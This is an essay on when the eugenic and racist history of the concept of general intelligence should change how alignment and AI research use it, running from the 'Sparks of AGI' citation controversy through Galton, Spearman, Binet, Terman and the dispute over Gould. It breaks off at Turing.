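# When the Origins of a Concept Should Change How Alignment Research Uses It

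## What it means to criticise a concept by its origins

An origin-based argument uses the history of a concept to conclude that people should doubt it, change it or stop using it. Philosophers call such a history a genealogy, meaning an account of how a concept or belief arose and why it persisted. In artificial intelligence, the best-known target is general intelligence, which critics trace to mental testing and to eugenics, the movement to "improve" human populations by controlling who has children. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, relies on the concept of general intelligence and on others with their own histories, such as utility, preference and existential risk.

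### A citation in a Microsoft paper

In spring 2023 a team at Microsoft Research led by Sébastien Bubeck posted *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. The team argued that GPT-4 could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields. They saw this as the first "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI with broad abilities at or above roughly the human level. To support that claim they needed a definition of intelligence, and they took one from a 1994 newspaper editorial.

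Emily Bender, who teaches linguistics at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, who leads research at the nonprofit Distributed AI Research Institute, objected. In *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, an excerpt from their book *The AI Con* (2025), they explain that Linda Gottfredson, an educational psychologist, wrote the editorial to defend *The Bell Curve*. That book, by their summary, is where Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray argued that racial groups differ in inborn intelligence, mostly for genetic reasons. Bender and Hanna told Bubeck about the editorial's context and contents, and by their account he and his co-authors quickly removed both the citation and the definition. Bender and Hanna credit him for that, and add that it "doesn't erase the racist roots of the general intelligence project."

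The editorial is more mixed than this summary suggests. In *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, Gottfredson (1994) set out 25 numbered conclusions. The first defines intelligence as a "very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, problem-solving, abstract thought and quick learning, and it mentions neither race nor genes. Race first comes up in item 5, where Gottfredson denied that intelligence tests are biased against Black Americans. In items 7 and 8, she put the average IQ of Black Americans at about 85 and that of whites at about 100. In item 22, she wrote that nobody had a definitive explanation of such gaps, that most experts thought environment was important, and that genetics "could be involved too", a suggestion that mainstream science now rejects.

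Bender and Hanna quote two of Gottfredson's sentences on heredity and move directly to racial hierarchy. One sentence concerns differences among individuals, and in item 22 Gottfredson warned against applying such explanations to groups. In the other, she wrote that IQs change little after childhood, after denying that people are born with fixed levels of intelligence. These points don't make the editorial a neutral source, but the definition and the racial claims are separate items on its list, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

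Deleting the citation changed less than it might seem. The Microsoft paper no longer pointed readers to the editorial, and the editorial lost the standing that a citation confers, but the paper kept its title and its claim about GPT-4. It also still had a problem that did not depend on the footnote, which Bender had raised in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (Hanna and Bender, 2023), the podcast episode where the pair first discussed the citation. She complained that the Microsoft tests lacked construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. A bar exam may reveal something about a future lawyer, but nobody had shown that it reveals anything comparable about a language model.

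The 1994 definition also appears in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which gathers some 70 definitions for AI researchers. It is fifth in the group of collective definitions. The fourteenth, credited to Wikipedia, lists almost the same abilities in almost the same order. Bubeck's team could have used that one instead without changing the rest of their argument.

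A later episode of the podcast (Hanna and Bender, 2025) makes Bender and Hanna's objection clearer. It discusses a new definition of AGI, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many co-authors, which is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human mental abilities. Hanna noted that John Carroll had signed the 1994 editorial. (Raymond Cattell signed it too.) But both hosts said the project would be eugenic even if nobody involved had such connections, because it quantifies intelligence and ranks people by it. If they are right, removing a citation, or replacing it with one to a psychologist without those connections, would not have fixed the problem.

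### Word, concept, conception and belief

These arguments easily go wrong because "intelligence" can refer to several things, and a criticism of one may not apply to the others. The table gives an example of each and shows what it would mean to change only that one.

| | What it is | Example | Changing it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | A label in some language | "Intelligence" | Writing "broad capability" and meaning the same |
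| Concept | A way of classifying or thinking about things | General intelligence: comparing people or machines by how able they are across many kinds of mental task | Describing separate abilities and no longer asking about overall ability |
| Conception | One particular way of spelling out a concept | Legg and Hutter's: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Going over to Gottfredson's list of mental abilities |
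| Belief | A claim that is true or false | That intelligence tests are not biased against Black Americans | Rejecting the claim and keeping the definition |

The experts Gottfredson approached in 1994 were already making these distinctions. She invited 131 academics to sign her statement, and of the 100 who replied before the deadline, 52 signed and 48 declined, for reasons ranging from fear of controversy to disagreement. Five of the 48 objected to particular items, which are beliefs. Another four disputed the concept of general intelligence itself as "not a useful concept". Gottfredson's table of the replies lists the same four as disagreeing with the statement's "conception of intelligence". That is a different objection, because someone who dislikes a conception can propose a better one, but someone who thinks the concept is useless has no reason to try.

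In these terms, Bubeck's team removed a conception and cut a link to a set of beliefs, but kept the word and the concept. Whether that was enough depends on how much people must assume to use the concept. Anyone who talks about general intelligence assumes that there is something general to talk about. Bender and Hanna think that users of the concept also assume that intelligence is a measurable quantity by which people and machines can be ranked. Gottfredson asserted measurability separately, as the second item on her list, as though it were a further finding. If it is, researchers can drop it and still talk about general intelligence, but if the concept makes no sense without measurability and intelligence can't be measured, they have to drop the concept too.

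Values complicate the sorting. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that intelligence is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. Someone who calls behaviour intelligent is partly calling it desirable. On their view, every conception of intelligence, including conceptions of machine intelligence, involves a choice about what is worth being good at, and people can object to that choice without disputing any fact.

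### How an idea is found and how it is justified

Defenders of a concept usually answer an origin-based argument by calling it a genetic fallacy, which means inferring that something is false or worthless from its origin alone. The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel used the name in 1934 for something slightly different. Srinivasan, in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, explains that they described two mistakes. The first is to assume that whatever is logically simplest must have come first in time, as social-contract theorists did when they worked out what "primitive" man must have done. The second is to substitute the history of a science, an art or an institution for an analysis of its structure. For example, someone who knew only the story of the 1994 editorial would know a lot about Gottfredson's motives but would be unable to say what her definition includes.

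Later writers moved the emphasis from structure to truth. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) quotes Abraham Kaplan, who describes the fallacy as judging an assertion by its source instead of by the evidence or argument for it. The word "alone" in the modern definition matters, though. In an example Ward takes from Larry Wright, a driver hears a clunking noise and comes to believe that the car needs servicing. The noise caused the belief and is also a good reason for it. Freud, by contrast, used a belief's origin against it. He traced the belief that good is rewarded and evil punished in the end to the helplessness of childhood, and concluded that nobody is justified in holding it. That conclusion is weaker than "it is false", and calling the argument a fallacy is not enough to answer it.

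The modern version of the fallacy draws on a distinction that the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach named in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). The context of discovery covers how someone arrives at an idea, and the context of justification covers the argument that supports it. Reichenbach illustrated the difference with a thinker who finds a theorem in one way and presents it to the public in another. Luck, vanity or a mistaken analogy may have helped the thinker find it. Psychologists and historians can study those influences, but a reader who wants to know whether the theorem holds has to examine the proof. The idea was not new, as Richardson points out in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, but Reichenbach's book helped make it canonical among philosophers of science.

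Reichenbach had experienced the opposite attitude himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his circle's views were labelled "Jewish philosophy" once Hitler was in power, and he lost both his university post and his work in radio. He moved to Istanbul in 1933 and wrote the book there. In *Logical empiricism in Turkish exile*, Roure (2022) considers this exile decisive for his theory of knowledge. The philosopher Ronald Giere, whom Ward quotes, suggests that Reichenbach wanted a theory of science with no room for a division between "Jewish and Aryan science", so that the soundness of a hypothesis could not depend on whether the person who proposed it was a Jew. This is a conjecture about his motives, and by Reichenbach's own principle his motives are no argument for the distinction, which has to stand on its merits.

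History can still matter under this distinction. Ward describes the mistake as assuming that an answer in one context automatically settles the question in the other. How an idea arose can bear on whether it is sound if someone shows the connection, for instance that the source was unreliable or that a false assumption came with the idea. Critics of the concept of general intelligence therefore need to show how its history bears on its soundness, and defenders who reply "genetic fallacy" before hearing that argument are dismissing it too early.

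### Invalid concepts and misused ones

Concepts are not true or false in the way that beliefs are, so they need their own standard. A concept is valid if it is fit for description, meaning that it picks out something real and assumes nothing false. Srinivasan calls much the same quality "aptness", and thinks that most of her arguments about the origins of beliefs also apply to concepts.

Xenophanes, a Greek philosopher who lived before Socrates, gave an early example of an origin that seems to undermine a concept's validity. He observed that the Greeks gave their gods clothing, voices and bodies like their own, and that horses and cattle would draw gods shaped like horses and cattle if they had hands. If he was right, the Greeks would have come to the concept of a god in human form whether or not such gods existed, so their having the concept is no sign that it refers to anything real. Srinivasan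 points out that the gods might look human all the same, but the Greeks lose a reason for confidence and would need to find another. She is also pessimistic about turning this sort of case into a general argument that people lack knowledge, so even here it is open to dispute how much the origin undermines.

German researchers coined the term "passive smoking" in the Nazi period, when they found that smoking also harmed bystanders. Boudry recounts that when Western countries later considered smoking bans, the tobacco industry was quick to bring up where the idea came from. But later researchers could test whether smoke harms bystanders without trusting anyone in Nazi Germany. If a government cited passive smoking as a ground for refusing smokers hospital treatment, it would need the further premise that people who endanger others forfeit medical care. This would be misuse, meaning a harmful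 use that needs premises the concept itself does not supply. A long record of such policies would be a reason to reject the added premise and to watch how officials use the concept, but not a reason to doubt that passive smoking exists.

We can tell the two apart by writing out the harmful argument in full and checking where each premise comes from. Gottfredson's last item is that research on intelligence can "neither dictate nor preclude any particular social policy", since findings cannot determine goals. In effect, she argued in advance that any harmful policy would be a misuse of the research. Bender and Hanna would answer that the concept already contains the ranking before any policy-maker adds a goal. Some criticisms of general intelligence concern validity, and would be just as strong if every pioneer of mental testing had been an egalitarian. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report one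 about g, the general factor, which summarises statistically how people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers extract g by factor analysis, which cannot on its own rule out other causes of the same pattern of scores.

A third possibility is that the harm belongs to the concept's function, meaning an effect that helps explain why people keep using it. Bender and Hanna write that the promise of measuring general intelligence has served to justify racial, gender and class inequality for more than a century. If that helps explain why institutions kept the concept, "misuse" would be too mild a description. Validity doesn't determine whether a concept has a harmful function, so this needs a separate test, based on evidence about who kept using the concept and why. Neither a definition nor a list of abuses will settle that. Reichenbach's own school, the logical empiricists,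 seems to have recognised grounds of this sort for rejecting a concept. Srinivasan cites an argument by the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright that they rejected racial classifications for political reasons, not epistemological ones.

Someone who has to decide what to do about an origin-based argument can take the questions in this order:

1. Restate the criticism as an argument, and identify whether its target is a word, a concept, a conception or a belief.
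2. Check the history on which it relies.
3. Ask whether that origin is evidence against the concept.
4. Look for inherited faults in the definitions and measurements now in use.
5. Separate misuse from function.
6. Choose a response: keep the concept, restrict it, redefine it or replace it.

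## Restating the criticism as an argument

"General intelligence comes from eugenics" reports some history and implies that something is wrong today, but it leaves out the steps in between. Before assessing such a criticism, it helps to write them out. Most origin-based arguments about concepts fit this form:

1. The concept arose or spread because of something bad.
2. Because of that, it has a certain feature today.
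3. A concept with that feature is faulty.
4. So the concept is faulty.

Historical research alone can establish premise 1 but not the others. Plunkett (2016), in *Conceptual History, Conceptual Ethics, and the Aims of Inquiry*, imagines a political philosopher, Jennifer, who learns that people haphazardly assembled her concept of privacy from several unrelated ones, under pressures that hardly anyone now remembers. This history does not by itself show that she should stop using the concept. She would also need to know what her inquiry is for and what makes a concept good or bad for that purpose.

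Critics often leave premise 2 unstated, and the contraceptive pill shows why it matters. The pill's origins are connected to the eugenics movement. But as Cueni and Queloz (2022) point out in *Theorizing the Normative Significance of Critical Histories for International Law*, someone who values the pill as a means of women's emancipation may justifiably think no less of it after learning this. For the eugenic connection to count against the pill, a critic would have to find something wrong with it as people use it now, for example that doctors press it on poor women who have not asked for it.

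The restatement should also name the target and the verdict. The target may be a word, concept, conception or belief, or an institution such as a university that selects students by test scores. The verdict may be that the target is false, unjustified, badly drawn or harmful. Not every verdict fits every target, since a concept or a university can't be false the way a belief can. The slogan about eugenics could mean several things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the early testers' beliefs about race were false, that "general intelligence" is a poor way to classify mental abilities, or that selection by test scores harms people.

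### Three kinds of debunking

To debunk something is to discredit it, which does not always mean showing that it is false. Queloz (2023) argues in *Debunking Concepts* that philosophers have concentrated on how genealogies debunk beliefs, and have therefore missed some of the ways genealogies can debunk concepts. He distinguishes epistemological, metaphysical and ethical debunking.

Epistemological debunking exposes a false claim that comes with the concept. Chemists who explained fire by phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, wrongly assumed that phlogiston existed, so their explanations failed. The false claim can also be about values. The philosopher Matti Eklund, whom Queloz discusses, thinks that some behaviour fits the concept "slutty", but that anyone who uses the concept takes a false moral claim for granted. A genealogy can reveal such a claim by showing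 who formed the concept, when, and in whose interest.

Metaphysical debunking shows that a concept divides the world badly, even if people can use it to say true things. Nelson Goodman's invented concept "grue" is an example. An object is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain time, or if it is blue and not examined before then. "This emerald is grue" is true of any green emerald that someone examines early enough. But the concept groups green things with blue ones according to when someone first examined them, and colours do not behave that way. A concept's origins can produce the same sort of mismatch. Queloz suggests that children who grow up partly in virtual reality might learn concepts there that suit virtual objects but not physical ones. Srinivasan calls a concept's fit with the structure of the world its aptness.

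Ethical debunking shows that a concept serves concerns that we do not share, or that we oppose. In Queloz's main example, a young woman has long judged herself by the concept of chastity. She comes to doubt that it goes back to divine commands, and to suspect that it now mainly serves men who want to restrain women's sexual behaviour. This gives her a reason to stop thinking in these terms, and over time she does. But people can still apply the concept correctly and with good reason. She can even grant that they know who is chaste, though she no longer wants that kind of knowledge herself.

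A critic can therefore debunk a concept even if every belief stated with it is true. Whether "she is chaste" is true depends on whether the person meets the conditions for chastity. The young woman objects instead to sorting people by those conditions and drawing conclusions about how they should live. The philosopher Richard Joyce held that a belief is undermined if one of its concepts is undermined. Queloz replies that this is so only if the belief implies that what the concept describes exists, and only if doubts about its existence damage the concept. Sometimes they don't, since scientists knowingly use idealisations that describe nothing real and find them no less valuable.

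Critics of general intelligence can make all three kinds of argument. They may say that no such ability exists, that the concept lumps together barely related abilities, or that it helps powerful groups justify their position. The first two arguments are about the concept's validity, and the third is about its function. Queloz warns that it can be too comfortable to treat an ethical failing as a factual error. Some critics argue, for example, that modern genetics has shown the concept of race to be empty. Even if they are right, other conceptions of race depend only on superficial features, not on genes or ancestry. Those conceptions do apply to people, so anyone who objects to them has to object to how people use them. Similarly, a proof that g does not exist would not discredit a conception of intelligence that never relied on g.

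### Whether the history adds anything

All of these faults are in the concept as it is now, so it is fair to ask why the argument needs history. Epstein (2010), in *History and the Critique of Social Concepts*, poses a dilemma. Suppose a critic finds that officials in Texas designed prison rehabilitation programmes for good publicity and not for the good of the prisoners. If the programmes still fail prisoners, the critic can find this out by studying them today, and the history is redundant. If they have since become good programmes, the history is irrelevant. Similarly, the faults of early general intelligence tests either survive in current definitions and tests, where researchers can look for them, or no longer matter.

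Epstein allows three ordinary uses of history. First, some claims are partly about the past, even if they don't seem to be. Calling a government legitimate may imply that voters chose it, which an investigation of the election could refute. Second, history can be evidence about the present. If politicians first redrew an electoral district to limit a minority's power, people have reason to doubt assurances that its boundaries protect minorities. Third, history can reveal alternatives by showing that people once managed without something that now seems inevitable. Epstein quotes the historian Fernand Braudel, who wrote that a French visitor who spent a year in London would learn little about England but a good deal about France.

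A history that reveals alternatives may not be meant to debunk anything. Ratcliffe (2025), in *Out of the Fly-Bottle*, distinguishes debunking genealogies from "problematising" ones, such as those of the French philosopher Michel Foucault. A problematising genealogy examines the framework within which people form their beliefs and, if that framework could have been different, makes room for other ways of thinking. Restating such a history as a proof that general intelligence is unreal would attribute to the critic a conclusion the critic never drew.

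Epstein finds these uses unremarkable, partly because they hardly depend on the origin being bad. A decent past can also reveal alternatives, as can another culture or a thought experiment. At most, a bad origin raises a suspicion that present evidence must then confirm. But that suspicion may be more useful than the word "redundant" suggests. Researchers can overlook a fault for decades if they have no reason to look for it, and they can tell which assumptions to check first if they know what the early testers wanted to prove.

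Epstein makes the stronger claim that history can reveal bad foundations in a concept even when people use it only to say true and harmless things. He uses "foundations" to mean the facts that give a word its meaning. In his example, a schoolgirl named Ashley says that her classmate Caitlin is a dork. Her remark is true if "dork" applies to anyone with certain traits, such as wearing trousers that are too short or getting good grades, and Caitlin has one of them. But the word covers those traits only because of practices that kept some pupils below others. Epstein calls the word "rotten" if such practices are essential to its having that meaning, and not just part of how it caught on.

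This deals with one half of the dilemma, the charge that the history is redundant. If Epstein is right about how words get their meanings, the word has the fault now, but even an exhaustive study of present-day society could miss it. Showing that the history is relevant is harder. Epstein himself asks why a word's foundations should matter if the word does no harm.

He answers with the word "hysteric", which he argues people should replace even in a society that no longer oppressed women. But he also supposes that the word's meaning would still link irrational emotion with women, and someone could learn that from a good dictionary without knowing any history. The example therefore doesn't show that bad foundations alone are enough reason to object to a concept. He also answers that rotten concepts usually do harm as well, and that their foundations explain why. In that case the harm is already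 a reason to object, and the history adds an explanation of the harm.

Epstein's claim therefore escapes the dilemma only for people who already think that foundations matter in themselves. That view is most plausible for words. Epstein suggests that older and newer terms for Black Americans may refer to the same people and differ only in their foundations, and a writer can change terms without giving up any idea. Even so, he doesn't think people must always drop a term with rotten foundations, since some racial terms may be needed to remedy past wrongs.

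To extend the argument to the concept of general intelligence, critics would have to show that eugenics helped determine what the concept refers to, not only that eugenicists used and spread it. If psychologists with egalitarian views could have arrived at the same concept by giving the same tests, eugenics is not among its foundations in Epstein's sense.

### Bender and Hanna's argument in steps

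Bender and Hanna write that discussions of intelligence, whether about people or machines, are "race science all the way down". They do not set out their reasoning in steps, but it can be reconstructed like this:

1. For more than a century, people have used the promise of measuring general intelligence to justify racial, gender and class inequality.
2. In doing so, they relied on a conception of intelligence as a measurable quantity by which to rank people.
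3. Discussions of intelligence today, about people or machines, rest on the same conception.
4. Any discussion that rests on that conception is race science.
5. So discussions of intelligence today, about people or machines, are race science.

Premise 3 connects the conception's past to its present use. Bender and Hanna assert something close to it when they write that talk of "humanlike intelligence" and "superintelligence" in AI systems rests on "this same conception". Premise 4 is not in their text, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. They also say that general intelligence cannot be measured. If that is true, the conception is flawed whatever its history, so the point belongs in a separate argument.

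To support premise 3, someone would have to show that current definitions, tests and arguments treat intelligence as a single quantity. They would also have to show that the work depends on this assumption, because a paper that reports a total score may lose nothing if the score is replaced with a list of separate abilities. Bubeck's use of the 1994 editorial is weak evidence for this premise, because the definition his team borrowed includes no claim about measurement.

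The premise is also too broad, because Bender and Hanna's own chapter discusses intelligence and rejects the conception in question. A premise about work that scores people or machines on one scale of general ability would be easier to defend. It would probably still cover the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and his co-authors, which Bender and Hanna criticised on their podcast.

Premise 4 can be read as a definition or as a causal claim. If it is a definition, any ranking by intelligence counts as race science. The conclusion then follows from premise 3, but it means less than it seems to, because a paper that compared two chatbots would count as race science even if nobody inferred anything about people from it. If premise 4 is instead the claim that such rankings help to keep racial inequality going, it needs evidence that they do so now, including when the things ranked are machines.

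If the argument is read as a causal claim, it is a case of ethical debunking. This version is more likely to succeed because it does not require any statement about intelligence to be false. Some possible evidence for it comes from Bender and Hanna, who report that the billionaires Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen are helping to finance the pursuit of AGI and have also called for more births, in Andreessen's case among elites in "developed societies". Bender and Hanna call this a modern-day eugenics. But these facts about two investors' views would count against the concept of general intelligence only if the concept helped to explain why the investors hold those views or why the views have influence.

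Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, covers much of the same history but draws a weaker conclusion. He traces the use of intelligence to justify hierarchies from Aristotle through colonial rule to eugenics. Yet he writes that this "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise" (the measurement of mental traits), and he takes no side on the science of general intelligence. He concludes that "intelligence" is a value-laden term and that its history may be influencing debates about AI.

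That conclusion also needs a premise connecting the concept's past to the present, and Cave openly assumes that its history "continues to inform beliefs today". He cites studies in which groups including American college students and Dutch high school teachers associated different racial groups with different degrees of intelligence. These studies are evidence about people's associations, not about the content of AGI definitions, so they support Cave's conclusion better than they would support Bender and Hanna's. Cave does not ask anyone to abandon the term, a suggestion he calls "quixotic".

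### Common errors

A concept does not mean something racist just because people used it to justify racism. One check is to ask whether someone could apply the concept and reject the racist conclusion without contradiction. A teacher does not contradict herself if she says that one pupil is more intelligent than another and that no race is superior to any other, so the racist conclusion is not part of what "intelligent" means. Critics may still be able to show that the concept has a racist function, but they need evidence of its effects.

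Another mistake is to infer what a concept does now from what it did at first. Queloz discusses this as "continuity failure" in *How Genealogies Can Affect the Space of Reasons*. Plunkett compares it to supposing that, because someone baked a chocolate cake to kill a person with a chocolate allergy, people must use the cake that way now. He adds that a concept's origin can still be helpful, though not conclusive, evidence of its present role.

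Epstein describes a "context fallacy", the assumption that the important features of a setting belong to every concept people used in it. The Nazis had the concept of a paperweight, but it would be absurd to bring Nazism into an analysis of paperweights. Critics of general intelligence have a better case, since eugenicists relied on the concept in their work. But the critics still have to show which of the eugenicists' assumptions, if any, became part of the concept.

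Defenders of a concept make a different mistake when they answer an ethical objection with evidence of accuracy. If test scores predict school grades, that is some reason to think the tests measure something real. But a critic may accept this and still object to what schools do with the scores, just as the young woman in Queloz's example accepts that people can tell who is chaste.

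## Checking the history of general intelligence

Critics who say that general intelligence comes from eugenics need to show more than two similar ideas some decades apart. Checking their claim means finding out what the later person took from the earlier one, which may have been a definition, a method, data or only a word. People who borrow a definition tend to quote it. Borrowed methods show up in the apparatus and formulas, and borrowed data in the tables. Words are the hardest to trace because people pick them up without knowing who used them before.

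Each link between two people falls into one of three grades, depending on the evidence. In a documented borrowing, a text shows that the later person took something specific from the earlier one. In a shared background, both drew on the same ideas or institutions, but no known document shows anything passing directly between them. In the third grade, they share only a word. Even when every link in a chain is a documented borrowing, nothing may have passed from the first person to the last. If psychologist B borrows A's apparatus, and C borrows a formula that B invented, C has taken nothing from A.

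### Galton and Spearman

The English scientist Francis Galton wanted to breed abler people before he had a test of ability. In *Hereditary Talent and Character* (1865), he set out to show that breeding can shape mental qualities as it shapes the bodies of animals. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), he wrote that it would be practicable to produce "a highly-gifted race of men by judicious marriages". His evidence was the family connections of judges, statesmen and other eminent men, and he took high reputation as a fairly accurate sign of high ability. The book also has a chapter on the "comparative worth" of different races. Galton later recalled in *Essays in Eugenics* that he had coined the word "eugenics" in his 1883 book on human faculty.

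In that 1883 book, Galton also reported that men of marked ability were unusually good at detecting small differences in weight. The English psychologist Charles Spearman took up the idea in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He credited Galton with "the first hint" of this line of research and modeled his test weights on Galton's. He calculated his main results with a formula from Karl Pearson, Galton's protégé, who later held a chair of eugenics in London.

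Spearman tested 123 people, most of them pupils at a village school in Berkshire or at a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow. He measured how finely they could tell apart musical pitches, shades or weights. For intelligence he used four rankings: examination order, examination order corrected for age, teachers' impressions, and common sense outside school. For the last, he asked the two oldest village children to rank the others. He concluded that a single "General Intelligence" ran through all these abilities. Other testers disputed this, including Godfrey Thomson. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) describes Thomson's long series of attacks on Spearman's theory.

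Spearman's documented borrowing from Galton in this paper is therefore limited to a question, a piece of equipment and some statistics. He did not take Galton's idea of what an able person is like. In 1890 Galton had suggested checking laboratory tests against an independent estimate of a man's powers, which might describe him as "mobile, eager, energetic; well shaped" and good at games, music and drawing. Spearman remarked that later investigators had preferred "a much less lively programme". The borrowed statistics are weak evidence of eugenic influence, because researchers in almost every science now use correlation.

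Spearman advocated eugenic measures, but they were not a premise of his 1904 argument. In a 1912 article, he and Bernard Hart imagined requiring a minimum score for voting and for having children. In *The Abilities of Man*, Spearman (1927) returned to the idea, writing that accurate measurement seemed to make it feasible to select people for citizenship "and even for the right of having offspring". He was partly reporting others' hopes, and he immediately turned to the growing doubts about the tests.

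Spearman's own history of the concept begins before Galton. He noted that people were estimating one another's "intelligyens" as far back as the fifteenth century, and he credited Herbert Spencer with making the concept prominent in modern psychology. Spencer first published *Principles of Psychology* in 1855, ten years before Galton's article. Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", so his influence on the concept raises concerns of its own. Still, this history means that the concept of intelligence as an ability that varies in degree is older than the eugenics movement, even if eugenicists helped to shape the conception that came to dominate mental testing.

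### Binet's test in American hands

The modern intelligence test descends from a scale of short tasks, not from Spearman's experiments. Binet and Simon (1905) published the scale in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* to identify French schoolchildren who needed special teaching. Alfred Binet reviewed Spearman's paper soon after it came out and was astonished by its conclusion, because he thought the sensory experiments were so poor. Galton's approach had already done badly in the United States, where James McKeen Cattell (not the Raymond Cattell who signed the 1994 editorial) tried sensory and physical tests on students at Columbia University. According to Crump Lab's *Intelligence testing*, these tests did not predict grades. Binet relied more on judgement, memory and language. He also rejected the view that a child's intelligence is fixed, and designed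 exercises to raise it.

American psychologists adopted the method but dropped much of that outlook. Henry Goddard ran the research laboratory at an institution for "feeble-minded" children in Vineland, New Jersey. According to Crump Lab's *Intelligence Testing*, he published an English translation of five of Binet's papers in 1916. The translator, Elizabeth Kite, had done the fieldwork for Goddard's study of the "Kallikak" family, which blamed generations of crime and vice on inherited mental defect.

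Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford, published his revision of the test in the same year. Terman (1916) dedicated the book to Binet's memory, and the test is called the Stanford-Binet, but his purposes for it went well beyond Binet's. In his opening chapter, *The Uses of Intelligence Tests*, he wanted schools to fit lessons to each child's ability and to find gifted pupils whom teachers had overlooked. He also predicted that testing would bring tens of thousands of "high-grade defectives" under state guardianship, which would end in "curtailing the reproduction of feeble-mindedness".

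Terman's test measured how a person answered questions in an exam lasting less than an hour. Much of his case for controlling reproduction rested on other evidence. He cited a study of 564 prostitutes in Chicago and judged that half or more were feeble-minded, although he acknowledged that nobody had given them mental tests. He counted 143 feeble-minded people among 480 Kallikak descendants, many of whom had died before such tests existed. In a passage that Cave quotes, Terman also called for experimental studies of racial differences and predicted, before the research was done, that they would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence".

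Terman admired Galton too. In *The intelligence quotient of Francis Galton in childhood* (Terman, 1917), he used records of Galton's early life to estimate the boy's IQ at close to 200. The Stanford-Binet took its method from Binet, but the belief that ability is inherited and that the state should act on it was closer to Galton's thinking. A history of the test therefore needs Binet to explain its contents and Galton to explain its link to eugenics.

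### From the army tests to the 1994 editorial

When the United States entered the First World War, a group of psychologists under Robert Yerkes, including Terman and Goddard, designed tests that many recruits could take at once. About 1.75 million men took them. Carl Brigham, a psychologist at Princeton, reanalysed the results in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923) and ranked a "Nordic race group" at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. Yerkes showed his approval of the book by writing its foreword.

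In a 1930 article on testing immigrant groups, Brigham withdrew the book's conclusions and called his own study "without foundation". Two of his reasons apply to the concept of general intelligence as well as to his racial claims. The army's total score combined results from tests that did not all measure the same thing, and the tests could not fairly compare people who had grown up with different languages. Brigham did not give up on testing, and had already developed the SAT, the American college admission test. Cave writes that he did so to keep the leading universities predominantly white, but gives no source for that motive, so the claim needs separate evidence.

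The signatures on the 1994 editorial are poor evidence of descent because they show who agreed with the text, not where the signers got their ideas. Nearly half of the experts who replied had also declined to sign. The career of one signer, Raymond Cattell, is better evidence. He took his doctorate under Spearman, campaigned in the 1930s for eugenic measures, and later divided general intelligence into two broad abilities, one for reasoning about new problems and one for acquired knowledge. His student John Horn developed this theory further, and John Carroll's survey of test data led to the combined Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Spearman's method therefore reached the 1990s through a teacher, his student and their published work.

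The Pioneer Fund, founded in 1937 with the eugenicist Harry Laughlin as its first president, later paid for some of Gottfredson's research. That is a good reason to check her claims about heredity and race carefully, but it doesn't help us judge her definition of intelligence.

### The dispute over Gould

Critics of AI take much of this history from one book, *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls intelligence in humans an ill-defined concept "based on race science", citing Gould. Cave uses the book for Brigham's retraction and for his summary of the whole field. Errors in the book would therefore affect several arguments that look independent.

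The best-known dispute is about how Samuel Morton, a Philadelphia physician, measured the capacity of skulls from around the world in the 1830s and 1840s. He used seed at first and later lead shot. Gould compared the two sets of published figures and noticed that the average for African skulls rose most when Morton changed to shot. He inferred that Morton had unconsciously packed the seed to suit his racial beliefs. In 2011 the anthropologist Jason Lewis and colleagues remeasured nearly half the collection, found Morton's shot measurements largely accurate, and accused Gould of bias instead. The philosopher Michael Weisberg replied that Gould had trusted the shot figures all along, so remeasuring the skulls could not refute his charge about the seed.

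In 2018 Paul Wolff Mitchell examined new evidence, Morton's own notes on the seed measurements, and concluded that they did not show the bias Gould had described. He also pointed out that the German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann had obtained similar figures in the same period and used them to argue for racial equality. If Mitchell is right, racism entered Morton's work through what Morton inferred from accurate measurements, rather than through biased measuring as Gould had argued.

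A second dispute concerns intelligence testing more directly. Gould held that the army results helped bring about the Immigration Act of 1924, which cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe. Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein argued in 1983 that Congress had paid the tests almost no attention, because they found hardly any mention of them in the debates and none in the act. Readers who distrust Herrnstein because he later co-wrote *The Bell Curve* can check this against the congressional record. Supporters of Gould's account can point out that Laughlin advised the House immigration committee as its expert on eugenics, so eugenic ideas could have influenced the law even if test scores added little. Officials had also linked testing with immigration before the army programme began. Scientific American's *Measuring Human Intelligence* (1915) described tests that the Public Health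 Service used "to Protect Our Racial Stock".

Gould also criticized a narrower target than some who cite him do. In the 1996 edition of *The Mismeasure of Man*, he explained that the book was about one particular theory, which treats intelligence as a single number that ranks people by fixed, inborn worth. He treated Binet sympathetically because Binet did not hold that theory. The book can therefore support a claim about the conception of intelligence that Terman and Brigham promoted. Even if Gould had been right about every skull, it would only weakly support the broader claim that the concept of intelligence is based on race science.

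### Turing and Koopman's genealogy

The documentary evidence is much thinner for the first work on machine intelligence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing's bibliography lists logicians, mathematicians, a neurosurgeon and the novelist Samuel Butler, but no mental testers. His game doesn't produce a score on a scale of ability.

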